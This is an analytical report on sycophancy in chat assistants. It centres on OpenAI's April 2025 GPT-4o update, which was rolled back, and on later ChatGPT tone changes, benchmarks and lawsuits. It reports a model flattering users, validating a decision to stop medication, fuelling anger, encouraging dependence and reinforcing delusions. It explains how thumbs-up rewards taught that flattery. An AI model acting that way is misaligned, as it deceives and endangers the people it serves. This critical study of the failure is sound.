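*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang et al., 2024), the most relevant large study for culture, compared four models speaking as members of an identity group with people from that group. Its human studies had 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. It found that models can misportray a group, by giving answers unlike those its members give for themselves, and flatten it, by giving answers that vary too little. If half the members of a group would take a job abroad and half would stay near their parents, a model that always answers that it would stay has flattened the group, even though many members would give the same answer.

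Wang and colleagues also warn that identity prompts can essentialise, or treat an identity as if it fixed what a person thinks. This warning is relevant to the cultural prompts that Tao and colleagues tested, which tell a model to answer as someone from a particular country. A model could match a national survey's average more closely and still flatten the differences between people in that country, since it could give the average answer every time.

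A culturally sensitive assistant, however, speaks to members of a group and seldom has to impersonate them, so it could portray a typical Thai office worker badly and still draft a suitable message to one. Thai office workers are best placed to judge that message. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers to score answers for cultural fit, but those were single answers to questions about culture.

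Insiders could also judge whether the assistant in a conversation correctly inferred where the user was from, and whether its adjustments felt considerate or patronising. Each conversation would need several raters from each place, because they may disagree about whether a hint is tactful or evasive. Ratings from the colleague who receives the message would be better still.

### After the rating

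People gave nearly all these ratings within minutes of a reply. Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to repair a relationship at the end of a single session, but didn't follow up to see whether anyone apologised. Intentions can fade, and the other person may get in touch first, so a half-point shift on a seven-point scale could prevent either many apologies or very few across millions of users.

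Repeated use could make the effect larger or smaller. People who received approval said they were more likely to come back, so they might hear more of it and consult their friends less. They might also learn that the model approves of everything and discount its praise. Repeated use could also change how much people value the model's empathy. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that people's reservations about AI support may weaken with experience, and call for studies of longer interactions. But people may also become irritated by sympathetic phrases that impressed them at first.

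Companies can already measure some of this, since they know who returns to a product and how often. But return visits are a poor measure of benefit, because approving replies also made people more likely to return in these experiments. In a more useful trial, researchers would randomly assign volunteers to differently steered versions of an assistant for several weeks. They would then find out whether the volunteers had settled the dispute, found work or talked to anyone else about their problem, and, where possible, what the other person in the dispute thought.

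## Steering in deployed products

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users, after a small test group had seemed to like it. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI then published two accounts of what went wrong, which makes this the best-documented failure of steering in a commercial product. OpenAI's later changes to ChatGPT's manner are harder to assess, because most of the evidence comes from short release notes and the company's own test scores.

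### Five days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April described better use of memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. They did not mention flattery or any new use of customer ratings. By 26 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the update improved the model's personality but that it "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

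Users shared screenshots of the chatbot praising whatever they wrote. One person reported on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A model can do these things without praising the user, for example by encouraging someone who is angry to send a furious message.

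The screenshots show that the failure happened, but not how common it was. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even a rare fault would have produced many examples. OpenAI could have measured the rate by running both versions on the same messages and counting the sycophantic replies, but neither of its accounts gives one.

### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a more complicated explanation on 2 May. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened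 its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose, for example, that a user describes a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on the thumbs data, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Reward used in training | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
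|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main reward + 0.3 × thumbs | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 × main reward | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 × main reward + 0.3 × thumbs | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The candid reply still scores higher than the flattering one if the developer only adds the thumbs data or only halves the main reward. Making both changes teaches the model to flatter, so a developer who tested each one separately would find nothing wrong.

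OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. This is plausible, since Cheng and colleagues' participants also gave higher ratings to replies that approved of their conduct. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one of the changes and compare how sycophantic they are. Neither account includes such a comparison. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a broad effect.

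### The wrong suspect in the system prompt

OpenAI confirmed that the phrase outsiders had suspected, a system prompt instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", did not cause the problem. Other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer than the problem had existed. Willison (2025), a software developer who had published the prompt's old and new wordings, reported both points in a later correction. The new wording, which told ChatGPT to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery, was an emergency stopgap while OpenAI replaced the model.

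The model's weights had changed along with the prompt, so comparing only the two prompts would have led to the wrong conclusion. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, argued that a prompt cannot simply switch off sycophancy once fine-tuning has built it into the weights. OpenAI says the new prompt removed much of the harm, but the company still carried out the full rollback.

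### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI had four kinds of checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in use | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | No problem reported |
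| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy directly. The user trial was especially unlikely to detect it, because the trial counted thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would pass easily.

The expert testers' doubts were the only warning. OpenAI released the model anyway and now calls that the wrong decision. The doubts may be less reliable than they look in hindsight, because testers may often feel that something is slightly off about a model that later causes no trouble, and the public would never hear about those cases. Some of the testers of this model had also worried more about the change in tone than about sycophancy.

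OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider trials with volunteers, and list known limitations when it announces an update. In its first account, OpenAI also said it planned to reward long-term satisfaction more heavily. This may help less than it sounds, because approval also made participants in Cheng and colleagues' study more willing to return.

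### Warmer, cooler and adjustable

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, many users found the new model cold. Paying customers protested so strongly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Altman said some of them had told the company that nobody had ever supported them before.

OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer, and kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner afterwards.

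| Date | Model or feature | Change that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Less formal, more phrases like "good question" |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer by default, with more personalities to choose from |
| December 2025 | Personalization settings | Users can ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm and emoji |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, through a new system prompt |
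| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less preaching |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | Shorter and less flattering |

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI said its internal tests of the warmer GPT-5 showed no increase in flattery. That result depends on what the tests counted. A test for agreement with false beliefs would not detect groundless praise, such as saying "good question" regardless of the question.

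Expressed empathy can also be out of place. By March 2026, users were complaining that ordinary conversations felt like therapy sessions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut ‘cringe’ replies and improve answer quality*. OpenAI said GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." It also reported 26.8% fewer hallucinations (invented facts) when the model searched the web and 19.7% fewer when it didn't. The update changed more than tone, so these figures don't show that dropping the soothing phrases improved accuracy.

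OpenAI has also responded to such complaints by giving users more control over ChatGPT's personality. After the rollback, the company wrote that a single default could not suit 500 million people across every culture. Users could already pick presets such as "Cynic" and "Listener", and the GPT-5.1 update added others, including "Friendly" and "Candid", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). The separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm followed on 19 December, and users can set each to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

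OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes these controls as changing the style of replies but not the model's capabilities. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth experiments give some reason to check whether style settings also affect accuracy. A system prompt asking for warmth lowered one model's accuracy on plain questions and raised another's.

A chosen personality also doesn't shape every response. OpenAI says a user who picks "Friendly" and asks for Python code will get ordinary code without friendly commentary. A saved memory that the user likes serious replies can override the preset, and so can an instruction during the chat. Two people with the same preset may therefore get quite different responses. This is usually what they want, but a researcher who tests ChatGPT with its default settings learns little about how it responds to either of them.

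OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it. If that means 0.1% of all weekly users, it is at least half a million people. The share doesn't measure how many users would have preferred GPT-4o as the default, because they had to select it from a menu.

### A political setting

Altman has suggested offering a similar choice for politics. In July 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order on ideological neutrality in AI that federal agencies use. The next month Altman said GPT-6 would comply, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks GPT-6 After Rocky GPT-5 Rollout*, which draws on a CNBC report. He described a default "middle stance" that users could shift in a conservative or progressive direction, as far as "super woke" or its opposite.

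One argument for such a requirement is that a government serves people of every party, so it shouldn't buy software that favours one of them. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, for instance, has good reason to insist that the chatbot doesn't promote a party. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as neutral. Fisher and colleagues argue that the centre is also a political position. An administration that judges its suppliers' neutrality has political views too. Taking a middle stance on questions that the evidence has settled would also create false balance.

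Altman's proposal to let users adjust the model also conflicts with OpenAI's own test of political bias, published later in 2025, which penalizes replies that amplify the user's slant. A "super woke" setting would do that, though at the user's request. Sorensen and colleagues would call this steerable pluralism, which is easier to defend for a debating speech than for a factual question. Two users with opposite settings who ask whether a vaccine is safe should get the same answer.

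### Fewer compliments and more errors

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the ChatGPT model for people who use the free plan, the cheap Go plan or no account, to make its replies shorter and reduce flattery. According to Infobae, OpenAI's safety report on the update says the new version makes more factual errors than the version from earlier that month on all six of the company's measures. The report shows these errors only in a chart, without exact figures, but gives scores for health questions.

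| Test (higher is better) | Early October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

OpenAI reports a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new MentalHealthBench score. If the old score is about as uncertain, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version still makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August.

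The model became less ingratiating and less accurate, which seems to be the reverse of the warmth experiments, but shorter replies may explain some of the lost accuracy. The average reply shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 characters to 2,970. A shorter answer to a health question may leave out a warning or a question about symptoms, and adjusting the score for length may not fully correct for that. OpenAI could separate the two effects by training one version only to be brief and another only to flatter less.

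The benefit is harder to assess than the drawbacks, because the public has figures for the shorter replies and lower scores but none for the reduction in flattery. The specialist website Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's announcement included no sample conversations and no comparison of how flattering the two versions were. Most paying subscribers will rarely notice the benefit or the drawbacks, because they get the updated model only after using up their GPT-6 allowance.

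That month, OpenAI also rewrote its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, the new version drops most of the detailed style rules and instead has the models adapt their tone to each person. That gives users more control but makes failures harder to define. If someone asks for constant encouragement, a tester needs some other standard to decide when encouragement has become sycophancy.

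### Distress, dependence and lawsuits

The most serious claims about GPT-4o concern people in crisis. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026 that linked long ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Some of the cases also involved other AI models. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o. Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of hiding features that make ChatGPT excessively accommodating so that people, including minors, keep using it.

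Transcripts can show that a model encouraged a delusion or failed to suggest getting help. Either is a serious fault whatever happened next, but researchers can't tell from a transcript what the person would have done without the chatbot. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide even if the model always responds well. To estimate the added risk, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions of the model, or none.

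OpenAI has since steered its models toward safer responses to distress. Under the Model Spec of October 2025, they should avoid language that could isolate users or make them rely emotionally on the assistant, and should acknowledge feelings without reinforcing false or harmful ideas. Pulipaka and colleagues similarly favour a warm correction for their flat-Earth user. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental-health experts cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. This relative figure leaves the remaining risk unclear, since a 70% cut could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

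OpenAI also reported a figure that is easier to interpret. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Independent researchers from City University of New York and King's College London also found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage dependence.

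MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026, covers everyday conversations as well as emergencies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that two specialists independently wrote grading criteria for each of 1,215 invented conversations, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on how much the behaviour would help or harm the person. More than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries, who together knew 19 languages, took part.

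OpenAI also consulted 44 adults in 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support, though only about the less serious conversations. Including them is sensible because people who receive help may judge it differently from professionals, as with the support seekers in the study of empathy ratings. But an average of fewer than three people per country is far too few to show whether a reply that comforts someone in Brazil would seem intrusive to someone in Japan.

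OpenAI wrote the benchmark, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results, which is an obvious weakness. Other researchers can partly remedy this by running the test, which is open, with a different grader. They can't use it to estimate how often ChatGPT fails real users, because its mix of topics doesn't match actual use. They would need a random sample of real conversations, which only OpenAI can draw.
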